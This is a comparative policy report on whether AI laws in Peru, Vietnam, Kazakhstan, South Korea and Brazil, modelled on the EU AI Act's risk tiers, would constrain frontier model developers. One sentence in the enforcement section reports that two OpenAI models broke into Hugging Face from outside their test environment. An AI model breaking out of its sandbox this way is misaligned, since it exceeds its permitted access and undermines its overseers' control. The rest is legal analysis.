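# Whether AI laws in the Global South modelled on the EU's risk tiers will constrain frontier model developers

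## The European risk tiers and the separate rules for frontier models

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, is the first comprehensive AI law. It sorts AI systems, usually by their use, into risk tiers such as prohibited, high risk and limited risk, which determine the legal duties that apply to each system. Several governments in Latin America, Asia and Africa have since drafted AI laws with similar tiers. It is unclear whether those laws, if parliaments pass them, would affect the companies that build the most powerful models.

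A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Nearly all frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, but many of their users live in other countries, whose governments have little say over how the developers test their models or when they release them. A law modelled on the EU's could give these governments more say. It could also use up scarce staff and money without changing what developers do, and a parliament that believed the law was working might delay more effective measures.

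Whether a law modelled on the EU's AI Act constrains frontier developers depends largely on which part of the Act it copies. The Act has a set of risk tiers for AI systems and a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, and only the model rules address frontier developers as such.

### How the tiers sort systems

The Act distinguishes models from systems, and its risk tiers apply to systems. According to the European Commission's help pages for the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds components such as a user interface. The tiers mainly bind providers, which are companies that develop systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which are companies that use systems in their own work.

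The Act forbids some practices outright. For instance, an employer may not use AI to read the emotions of its staff, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are lawful but subject to heavy duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list covering eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control management. The next tier down involves only transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot, for example, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The tiers impose no duties on other systems, such as spam filters. While preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that this group would make up 85% of all systems.

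Most of the law's requirements apply to the high-risk tier. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must set up a risk management system, keep training and test data to a quality standard, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack. The provider then puts the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements, in some cases by an outside body), registers it in an EU database and gives deployers instructions for use. After launch, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

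These duties depend on a system's purpose, and a frontier model has no single purpose. If one firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a large language model and another uses the same model to write recipes, the recruitment tool is high-risk and the recipe writer is not. The firm that put the recruitment tool on the market bears the duties for it. Article 25 of the Act requires the model's developer to agree in writing with that firm on the information and technical access the firm needs. But the high-risk tier does not require the developer to find out whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

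A developer can sometimes avoid even the duty to cooperate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the first substantive changes to the Act in July 2026. Under the amended Article 25, a customer who turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one becomes the provider. The original provider must help with documents and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. It is unclear how far a company can rely on its terms of use for this, and the law firm Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) refers readers to Commission guidelines on the limits.

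A new prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It covers systems built for the purpose, and also systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and whose provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The amending act lists data cleaning, refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests) and output filters among the possible safeguards. A frontier developer that sells an image-generating assistant therefore has a duty under the risk tiers that can affect how it trains a model. However, the duty concerns only these two kinds of content, not the large-scale dangers for which the Union wrote its model rules.

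### The rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had the risk tiers but no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added one in negotiations that ran through 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The Commission had designed the tiers for products with a known use, following the pattern of EU product-safety law, so legislators needed a different trigger for duties on models that could do almost anything.

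That trigger is the model itself, whatever its use. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, supply information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions.

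Developers of a smaller group of models have further duties because of systemic risk, which in EU law means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the Union market. The classification rule, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces as amended, is based on "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

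As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would exceed it. In 2025 the European Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk. The legal class does not exactly match the frontier, because more models will cross the fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, whereas the frontier moves with the best models. Still, a frontier model in late 2026 will almost certainly be above the threshold.

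Article 55 sets out what the provider of a model with systemic risk must do in addition. It must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that the model could create in the Union;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and intrusion.

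The provider must also notify the Commission that it is developing such a model, and an open licence does not exempt it from these duties. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other adequate means.

A country that copies only the risk tiers gives up the duties on this list. Its law could require a bank to document and supervise a credit-scoring tool built on a frontier model, but the model's developer would still decide how to test the model for dangerous capabilities, how well to protect it from theft, and whether to tell any public authority when something goes wrong. Legislators can overlook this gap because the tiers look complete on their own and the term "high risk" sounds as if it covers the most powerful models.

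### Reach, supervision and fines

The Act claims to apply to companies outside the Union's borders. Article 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), binds any provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A second rule, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers of systems whose output is used in the Union. Slaughter and May's lawyers regard the first rule as reasonably well established in EU law and the second as difficult. The difficulty matters little for frontier models, because the second rule concerns systems, and a developer that sells access to its model in Europe has placed it on the market and so falls under the first rule.

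The EU can enforce its rules on foreign companies more easily when someone in the Union can be held to them. Before a foreign company places a general-purpose model on the Union market, it must appoint an authorised representative established there, according to the text of the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Authorities can then deal with the representative instead of the provider. Under the rest of the provision, in *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the representative must end the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law, and must inform the AI Office at once. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

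The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the model rules for the whole Union, so a frontier developer faces one authority instead of 27 national ones. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to do so, order corrective measures, and impose fines. Companies that build on a model can report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by its provider through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026).

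The 2026 amendments extended the Office's remit to many systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include most developers' chat assistants. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems that law enforcement authorities provide. For the systems it covers, the Office can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, order access and charge companies that break the rules for the cost of supervising them. It can also force cooperation through penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

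Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, providers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches of the model rules, including refusing access for an evaluation or sending incomplete or misleading information. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Prohibited practices carry a higher maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal reference page.

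The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people. That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reported, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for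 information* (Mätzler).

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The amending act moved only some of the Act's dates. The table combines these changes with the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and the Commission's rule for older models.

| Part of the Act | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
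| Transparency duties | Apply since 2 August 2026; providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk duties for the listed uses | Will apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Will apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of model providers (Articles 53 to 55) | Apply since 2 August 2025; models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 |
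| Fines for model providers | Possible since 2 August 2026 |

Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk tier because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. According to a European Parliament briefing, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 who their single contact point for market supervision was, though all should have named one by August 2025. The National Law Review warned companies against reading the amendments as a broad pause. That is certainly right for frontier developers, because the model rules kept their dates and the penalties for breaking them took effect on schedule.

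A country that copies only the tiers adopts a high-risk regime that the EU has not yet managed to apply, despite its large budget and decades of experience regulating products. There is so far no European experience of enforcing the high-risk duties to learn from. The regime could still work elsewhere, and a shorter list of duties that relies less on technical standards might be easier to start applying.

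### What it takes to constrain a developer

A law constrains a developer if it changes what the developer builds, tests, releases or discloses, compared with what it would have done without the law. This makes constraint harder to achieve than compliance. For example, a developer that already publishes a safety report with every model complies with a new duty to publish one as soon as the law takes effect, without changing what it does.

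A law can constrain a frontier model developer only if it is in force, it covers the model, it applies to the company, the state can enforce it, and it adds to the company's existing duties.

Passing a law does not immediately put its duties in force. The EU's high-risk duties became law in 2024 but bind nobody until December 2027, and duties in a bill still before a parliament are even further from applying. "In force" therefore has to mean that the particular duty already applies.

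A law covers frontier developers only if its definitions attach some duty to the frontier model or to what its developer does with it. The contrast between Europe's risk tiers and its model rules shows most clearly how a long and demanding law can fail to do this. Whether the law reaches a developer depends partly on its wording, since a law can claim extraterritorial scope in a sentence, and partly on whether the country has any hold over the company through a representative, a local subsidiary, assets, or a market the company would not want to lose.

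Enforcement capacity means the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and political backing that a regulator needs to find and punish a breach. The EU itself lacked part of this capacity from August 2025 to August 2026, when model providers had legal duties but the Commission had no power to fine them.

The last condition is that the law provides additional oversight, meaning information, testing or control over a frontier model that no existing law or company practice supplies. If developers follow EU rules worldwide, which is one form of what scholars call the Brussels effect, a law that closely copies those rules may require only what developers already do.

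If any one of the five conditions fails, the law will have no direct effect on a frontier developer. Large fines, for example, do nothing if the law's definitions don't cover the model, or if no official can tell a serious evaluation from a poor one. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold together about 17% of the time. In practice the conditions are linked, since a government willing to pass a strict law is also more likely to fund a regulator, so the true figure would be higher, though it could not exceed the probability of the least likely condition.

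There are two objections to this strict test. The first is that a company may obey a law nobody can enforce, to protect its reputation or stay on good terms with a government. That does happen, and it counts as a change in conduct, but it lasts only as long as compliance is easy for the company, and the burdensome duties are the ones most likely to change how a model is released or tested. The second is that laws also work indirectly. A bank with duties under a high-risk tier may press its model supplier for documents the supplier would not otherwise have written, and even a bill that never passes can give a government more leverage in talks with a company. The five conditions test for a legal duty that binds the developer itself. They do not rule out indirect influence, but showing it requires separate evidence that a developer did something differently.

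## What counts as copying, and the copies already in force

Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan already have AI rules in force that sort systems into risk tiers, and all three reuse parts of the EU's AI Act. How much they affect frontier developers depends on whether those parts include the Act's rules for AI models.

### Four degrees of borrowing

The closest form of borrowing is to reuse another law's text. The test is to compare the two laws for matching runs of words, especially in exceptions and small details that two drafters are unlikely to have invented separately.

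A government can also copy another law's structure but write it in its own words. One can test for this by comparing who bears each duty under the two laws, what triggers it, and whether it applies before or after launch.

Some laws borrow only the EU's vocabulary, using a term such as "high risk" but attaching it to a different trigger or different consequences. One check is to replace the term with a neutral label, such as "category A", and see whether the rule still resembles the European one.

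Finally, a government may cite the EU Act in explanatory documents or ministers' speeches but pass a law that contains no matching duties.

These degrees of copying describe single provisions better than whole laws, because one law can take its bans from the EU and its risk tiers from somewhere else.

A law with three risk tiers may not be copied from the EU Act, because risk-based regulation is older than the Act. Regulators sorted medical devices by risk decades ago, and a 2019 Canadian directive set four impact levels for automated decisions in government. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, quotes a 2023 Singaporean strategy that calls for "risk-based, tiered" measures, although Singapore regulates AI sector by sector.

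Wording that matches the EU's may come from a shared source. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and EU legislators adopted most of it. Peru's definition, in El Peruano's *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), ends with a separate sentence on how systems differ in autonomy and in adaptation after deployment, which appears in the OECD's definition but not the EU's. Vietnam's definition, in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), covers both points in its main clause, as the EU's does. Peru's drafters therefore probably used the OECD text for this definition, while Vietnam's probably used the EU's.

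The objection therefore holds for tiers and definitions taken alone. A detail peculiar to the EU Act is better evidence of copying if a drafter starting from scratch would have had no particular reason to include it.

### Peru

Peru's Law 31814 of July 2023 mostly states principles. The most important rules are in the 2025 regulation, according to *Informe legislativo 18* by CELE, a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), by the law firm Osterling, reports that the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2026. The regulation prohibits some uses of AI, allows high-risk uses under conditions and classes everything else as acceptable risk.

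Peru's rules share several details that are peculiar to the EU Act. The education entry in the high-risk list has the same four parts as the European one: admission, evaluation of learning outcomes, the level of education a person receives, and forbidden behaviour during exams. Credit scoring is high-risk except when it is used to detect financial fraud, as in the EU Act. The ban on predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality traits follows the official Spanish version of the EU Act almost word for word, but omits "solely", which makes the Peruvian ban wider on paper. Emotion recognition in workplaces and schools has the European exception for medical or safety reasons, though Peru moved the practice from the prohibited tier to the high-risk one.

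The duties are much lighter than Europe's. A company that develops or deploys a high-risk system must keep a record of how it works and what data it uses, tell users its purpose, and provide for human oversight of significant decisions in areas such as health and finance. The company does not need a conformity assessment. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact in advance, but companies can choose whether to, and the government offers official recognition to those that do.

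Peru's AI regulation imposes no duties specific to general-purpose models, sets no compute threshold and has no clause on companies abroad. It covers private organisations that belong to the National Digital Transformation System, the country's framework for coordinating digital policy.

The decree also sets no fines and gives the supervising office, the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, no additional money. The office can request information and send recommendations or technical alerts. When it learns of a suspected violation of rights, it passes the case to another authority, such as the data protection agency, which applies its own penalties. A bill published by the Congreso del Perú would make breaches of the law and the regulation punishable under existing sectoral regimes, which suggests its sponsors see a gap in enforcement.

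The duties for larger companies are being phased in, so there has been little to enforce so far. They have applied since September 2026 to uses in health, education, justice, security, the economy and finance. They start only in September 2029 for uses outside any listed sector, which presumably include a general chat assistant.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia wrote in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that Vietnam had lifted many of the concepts from the EU Act. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, wrote in *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026) that the two laws use similar terms but have many discrepancies.

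Both descriptions fit, because Vietnam mainly copied the structure of the EU's law. Providers of high-risk systems have most of the same duties as in Europe, including a conformity assessment before the system goes into use. An outside body assesses systems on a list that the Prime Minister draws up, and providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own. Systems that people could mistake for a human, or whose output they could mistake for human work, form a medium tier with transparency duties. Each duty falls on the same party, and at the same stage, as in Europe.

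Some of the departures from the EU Act could matter to frontier developers. Providers must tell the Ministry of Science and Technology how they classify a medium-risk system before they put it into service. A general chat assistant would normally be in this tier, and the EU has no such step for chatbots. The law also counts anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model, or part of one, as a developer. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and inform the authorities. Another article requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure. The EU Act has no equivalent, and depending on which applications the Prime Minister lists, this rule could affect foreign suppliers more than the risk tiers do.

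The law mentions general-purpose models only as something for the state to support, particularly models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. It has no compute threshold and no duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

Vietnam's AI law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI activities in the country. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, the provider also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A foreign provider of a medium-risk chat assistant does not have to meet these requirements.

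The law sets no maximum fine and leaves the amounts to the government. Systems already operating before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Until then the authorities can suspend such a system only if it threatens serious damage.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's law, in force since 18 January 2026, shows why it would mislead to judge a whole statute as a copy or not. Its risk tiers have little in common with the EU's and borrow at most the vocabulary. According to an unofficial translation of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a system is minimal, medium or high risk depending on what would happen if it broke down or stopped. The owner classifies the system under existing information technology rules. A tool that rejects job applicants unfairly but never crashes could therefore stay out of the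 high-risk tier, whereas the EU lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The law also has a separate scale for autonomy, which ranges from systems that only make recommendations to systems whose decisions nobody can correct.

Kazakhstan's law forbids classifying people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or by known, assumed or predicted characteristics, which is very close to the EU's ban on social scoring. It also bans manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and sorting people by biometric data. Its article on risk management repeats the EU's sequence, from known risks under the intended purpose to foreseeable misuse and then to "appropriate and targeted" measures, but applies it to all AI systems, while the EU requires it only for high-risk ones.

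Kazakhstan's AI law has no duties specific to general-purpose models, and its definitions fit them badly because it describes an AI model as software for "specialized tasks". Its duties fall on the owners and holders of systems. Khamidullina, in a legal guide current to June 2026, points out that the law does not define a developer or distinguish international suppliers such as OpenAI from local integrators and system owners. The law's bans cover systems created or operated in Kazakhstan, and it has no provision for a local representative.

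Kazakhstan's fines are small. A large company pays US$850 for a first offence and US$1,700 for a repeat within a year, according to EY's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* gives the higher figure as 865,000 tenge. The fines apply only to misleading people by not disclosing AI-generated content and to causing harm by failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system. No known case has tested whether either offence applies to a foreign model developer.

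### South Korea as a comparison

South Korea is outside the Global South, but its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines risk categories with a rule for very large models. The act lists ten areas of "high-impact AI", including energy, medical devices, loan assessments and student assessment, and lets the government add more by decree (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). It has none of the bans that the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists for the EU.

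Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, concludes that South Korea modelled the act on the EU's but made it less strict. The act's term "high-impact AI" came from a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. Its compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* shows that officials considered the American standard when they chose it. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the threshold, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

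The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria alongside computation. Operators of models that qualify may have to identify, assess and reduce risks and maintain a risk management system. The EU's rules for models began to apply in August 2025, so when Jie (2026), in the Korea Herald's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, calls South Korea the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI, that is correct only if one leaves out the EU.

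The act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign company with no office there must appoint a domestic representative if it exceeds 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in total revenue in the previous year, 10 billion won in AI service revenue, or one million daily users in Korea. Large frontier developers will exceed the total revenue threshold.

The penalties are weak by comparison. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about US$21,000), or roughly 0.003% of a year's revenue for a company just above the total revenue threshold. Companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, or defying a corrective order or an inspection. A developer that skipped its risk assessment could therefore be fined only after ignoring an order to carry one out. The ministry's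 stronger power is to suspend a service that threatens safety.

South Korea is generally deferring investigations and fines under its AI Act for at least a year from January 2026, except for serious harm such as loss of life. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

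The ministry also changed the act's design through its decree and guidelines. According to Park, officials reinterpreted the law to treat companies deploying AI as users in need of protection and to shift most duties to developers and distributors. A presidential council has since told the ministry to prepare amendments. A government can import a structure by statute and then alter it by decree, so comparing the statutes alone would have missed this change.

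### What the copies left out

The table applies the degrees of borrowing to each part of the four laws.

| Law | Bans | Tiers and high-risk list | Duties for high-risk systems | Duties for general-purpose or very large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Text | Text | Vocabulary | None |
| Vietnam | Vocabulary | Structure | Structure | None |
| Kazakhstan | Text | Vocabulary at most | Text, for risk management | None |
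| South Korea | None | Structure | Structure, with less stringency | Own rule with an American threshold |

All four laws adopt some of the EU's approach rather than just citing it, but the three from the Global South lack the part of the EU Act that specifically addresses frontier developers.

This is not because their drafters worked from an early version of the Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban predicting crimes from personality traits, recognising emotions at work or inferring beliefs from biometric data. Legislators added these bans in the same negotiations that produced the rules for models. The Peruvian and Kazakh drafters copied some of these later bans, so they must have used a text that also contained the rules for models, or at least a source derived from such a text. Vietnam passed its law four months after the EU's duties for model providers began to apply.

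These countries may well have left out rules for models deliberately. Enforcing such rules requires an authority that can evaluate a frontier model, and these countries would have to build that authority from nothing. A government that wants its own general-purpose models, as Vietnam's does, also has a reason not to burden them with rules.

### Competing explanations for the borrowing

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. The effect is de jure when other states enact similar laws, and de facto when companies follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises her conditions for the effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate and a preference for strict rules. Companies must be unable to escape the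 rules by moving their business elsewhere, and making a separate product for Europe must be costly.

Bradford's main digital example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which influenced legislation in California and Brazil. In *Digital Empires* (2023) she suggested that AI might be the next case. Crum notes that the book does not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model.

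Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed early forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the EU's rules, and thought the de facto form particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. The study appeared in August 2022, before the Act had any rules for models, so its forecast applies mainly to high-risk products and much less to how a developer would test or release a frontier model.

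Later evidence is mixed. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and treated Peru as an exception with doubtful enforcement. That count leaves out Vietnam and Kazakhstan. On the de facto effect, Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026) reported that 47% of companies citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Park sees a general move towards lighter regulation since 2025, which includes the EU's postponement of its own duties for high-risk systems.

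Crum proposes a different theory, experimentalist governance, in which regulators facing an uncertain technology watch one another and copy selectively, with no central rule-setter. South Korea's mixture of European structure, Canadian terminology and an American threshold fits this theory better than one of European dominance. The Peruvian and Kazakh laws also fit it better, since they use European sentences for some purposes and ignore the EU for others.

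Neither theory settles why a particular government borrowed. Bradford's account would suggest market access, which was a real motive in data protection because countries wanted personal data to keep flowing from Europe. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, because a Peruvian company that sells a high-risk system in Europe must meet the Act's requirements whatever Peruvian law requires. If market access were the motive, exporters would probably lobby for the law, and its text would probably provide for European recognition of local checks. Vietnam's law does encourage mutual recognition of conformity assessments, which is weak evidence for this motive there, but Peru's regulation and Kazakhstan's law have no such clause.

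If drafters simply wanted a ready-made text, their laws should closely copy minor details and include passages that fit badly in their new setting. Peru's fraud exception and Kazakhstan's risk management article match this pattern. The desire for a ready-made text may be the best explanation for both, although copied wording shows only how officials wrote a law, not why the government wanted one.

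Evidence of EU funding or advice would appear in project agreements, or in comments from European experts dated before a draft changed. The texts of the laws cannot show whether the EU provided either.

Reputation may lead a government to copy the EU either because it trusts European regulators or because it wants to look advanced itself. Explanatory documents that praise the European model would suggest trust, but Vietnamese and Korean officials have put more emphasis on being early. *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*, published by the state news agency's VietnamPlus, placed Vietnam among a select group of countries with dedicated AI legislation. Park describes Korean lawmakers as competing for credit for passing the first AI law.

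The role of domestic rights campaigns is easiest to trace in South Korea, where civic groups demanded a European-style law with prohibitions. In 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later, and the National Assembly eventually removed it. The groups did not get the prohibitions they wanted. Their pressure can explain why the act includes regulation at all, but not how that regulation is designed.

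Park attributes the act's design to the ministry. Its AI division grew out of a telecommunications regulator that had long sought to extend its authority, and a single law for all sectors gave the ministry a claim over AI that sector-by-sector rules would have divided among rivals. Park is not neutral, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against following the EU, and he relies partly on his own observations and on officials' informal remarks. But his account fits what happened after the political mood turned against strict regulation. The ministry kept the European-style act and its own authority over AI, but narrowed the act's scope by decree and deferred the fines.

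## Brazil's bill: its risk tiers and its passage through Congress

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is broader than the laws in Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. It has risk tiers for AI systems and a short set of duties for developers of general-purpose and generative AI. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but as of late November 2026 it was stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

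### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a single text that could replace several earlier AI bills. The commission's rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a data protection scholar. Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023. That August the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine it together with rival bills, according to the report of the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. Gomes had a large say over the text because a rapporteur in Congress writes the committee's opinion and usually a new version of the bill.

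The rewriting took more than a year. The Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists more than 240 amendments, a vote postponed in July 2024 and three further revisions by Gomes between 28 November and 5 December. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), along with resistance from right-wing parties, for a failed attempt to hold a vote.

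The last dispute was about disinformation, with the opposition objecting to parts of the draft that required AI systems to respect the "integrity of information". Gomes cut some passages, and a deal between government and opposition then let the committee approve the bill on 5 December without a recorded vote, Brasil de Fato reported. The high-risk list no longer included algorithms that recommend content on social media. The full Senate adopted the text on 10 December, with four senators registering their opposition, and sent it to the Chamber in March 2025.

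### Banned and high-risk uses

The Senate text circulates in English as a machine translation from the law firm Campos Thomaz, which is adequate for understanding the bill's structure but unreliable on details of wording. The bill places duties on developers, distributors and applicators, its word for deployers. Its two risk tiers are uses of "excessive risk", which Article 13 prohibits, and high-risk uses, which Article 14 lists.

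The prohibitions cover systems meant to induce people to harm themselves or others, to exploit people's vulnerabilities, to judge from personality or past behaviour whether someone will commit a crime, or to help produce child sexual abuse material. Public authorities may not give citizens universal social scores. The article also bans autonomous weapons and, with four exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public spaces. The exceptions include searches for missing people and the recapture of fugitives.

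Two of these bans did not come from the EU. The EU's AI Act has no ban on autonomous weapons because it does not apply to military systems. Brazil's ban may cover almost nothing, though, because Article 1 of the bill exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. The Senate also voted to ban systems for producing child sexual abuse material about a year and a half before the EU banned them.

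A sentence in Article 13 could affect frontier developers directly, because it requires developers to take measures to prevent the use of their systems for the prohibited purposes. The translation does not limit this duty to systems built for those purposes, so a company offering a general chat assistant in Brazil would have to take measures to stop users from generating abuse images, for example. The bill does not specify how extensive these measures must be. Since the large developers already train their models to refuse such requests, the duty might change little.

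The high-risk list has twelve entries, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, justice, health, autonomous vehicles and border control. Regulators could add new uses after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. One criterion is a high potential for systemic damage, for instance to cybersecurity. This criterion is closer to the large-scale dangers of frontier models than anything on the list, but regulators could still add only uses of AI, not models.

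Much of the list is European, and its wording shows that the jurists worked from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. One entry covers tools that let police search large data sets, from different sources or in different formats, for patterns of behaviour. The proposal had nearly the same entry, which EU legislators deleted before they passed the Act. Brazil's ban on social scoring applies only to public authorities, as the proposal's did, whereas the final Act's ban also covers companies. The jurists finished their work in December 2022, a year before the EU settled its text. Later drafters added parts of the finished Act, such as an exception for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

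Mixing the sources left a contradiction in the Senate text. A single high-risk entry in the EU's 2021 proposal covered both predicting offences by profiling people and assessing their personality traits or past criminal behaviour. The Senate text bans such assessments but lists prediction by profiling as high-risk. Police probably cannot profile someone without assessing that person's characteristics or past behaviour, so the same tool could fall into both tiers.

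### One optional assessment and one compulsory one

The bill as introduced in 2023 required a preliminary assessment of every system before it went on the market, to determine its risk tier. The Senate made the assessment optional. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, reproduces Article 12, under which the company or other agent "poderá realizar" (may carry out) the assessment. The article treats the assessment as good practice. A company that carries one out may get credit for it if an authority later penalises the company, and may get priority when it applies for a conformity assessment. The coalition proposed rewriting the article.

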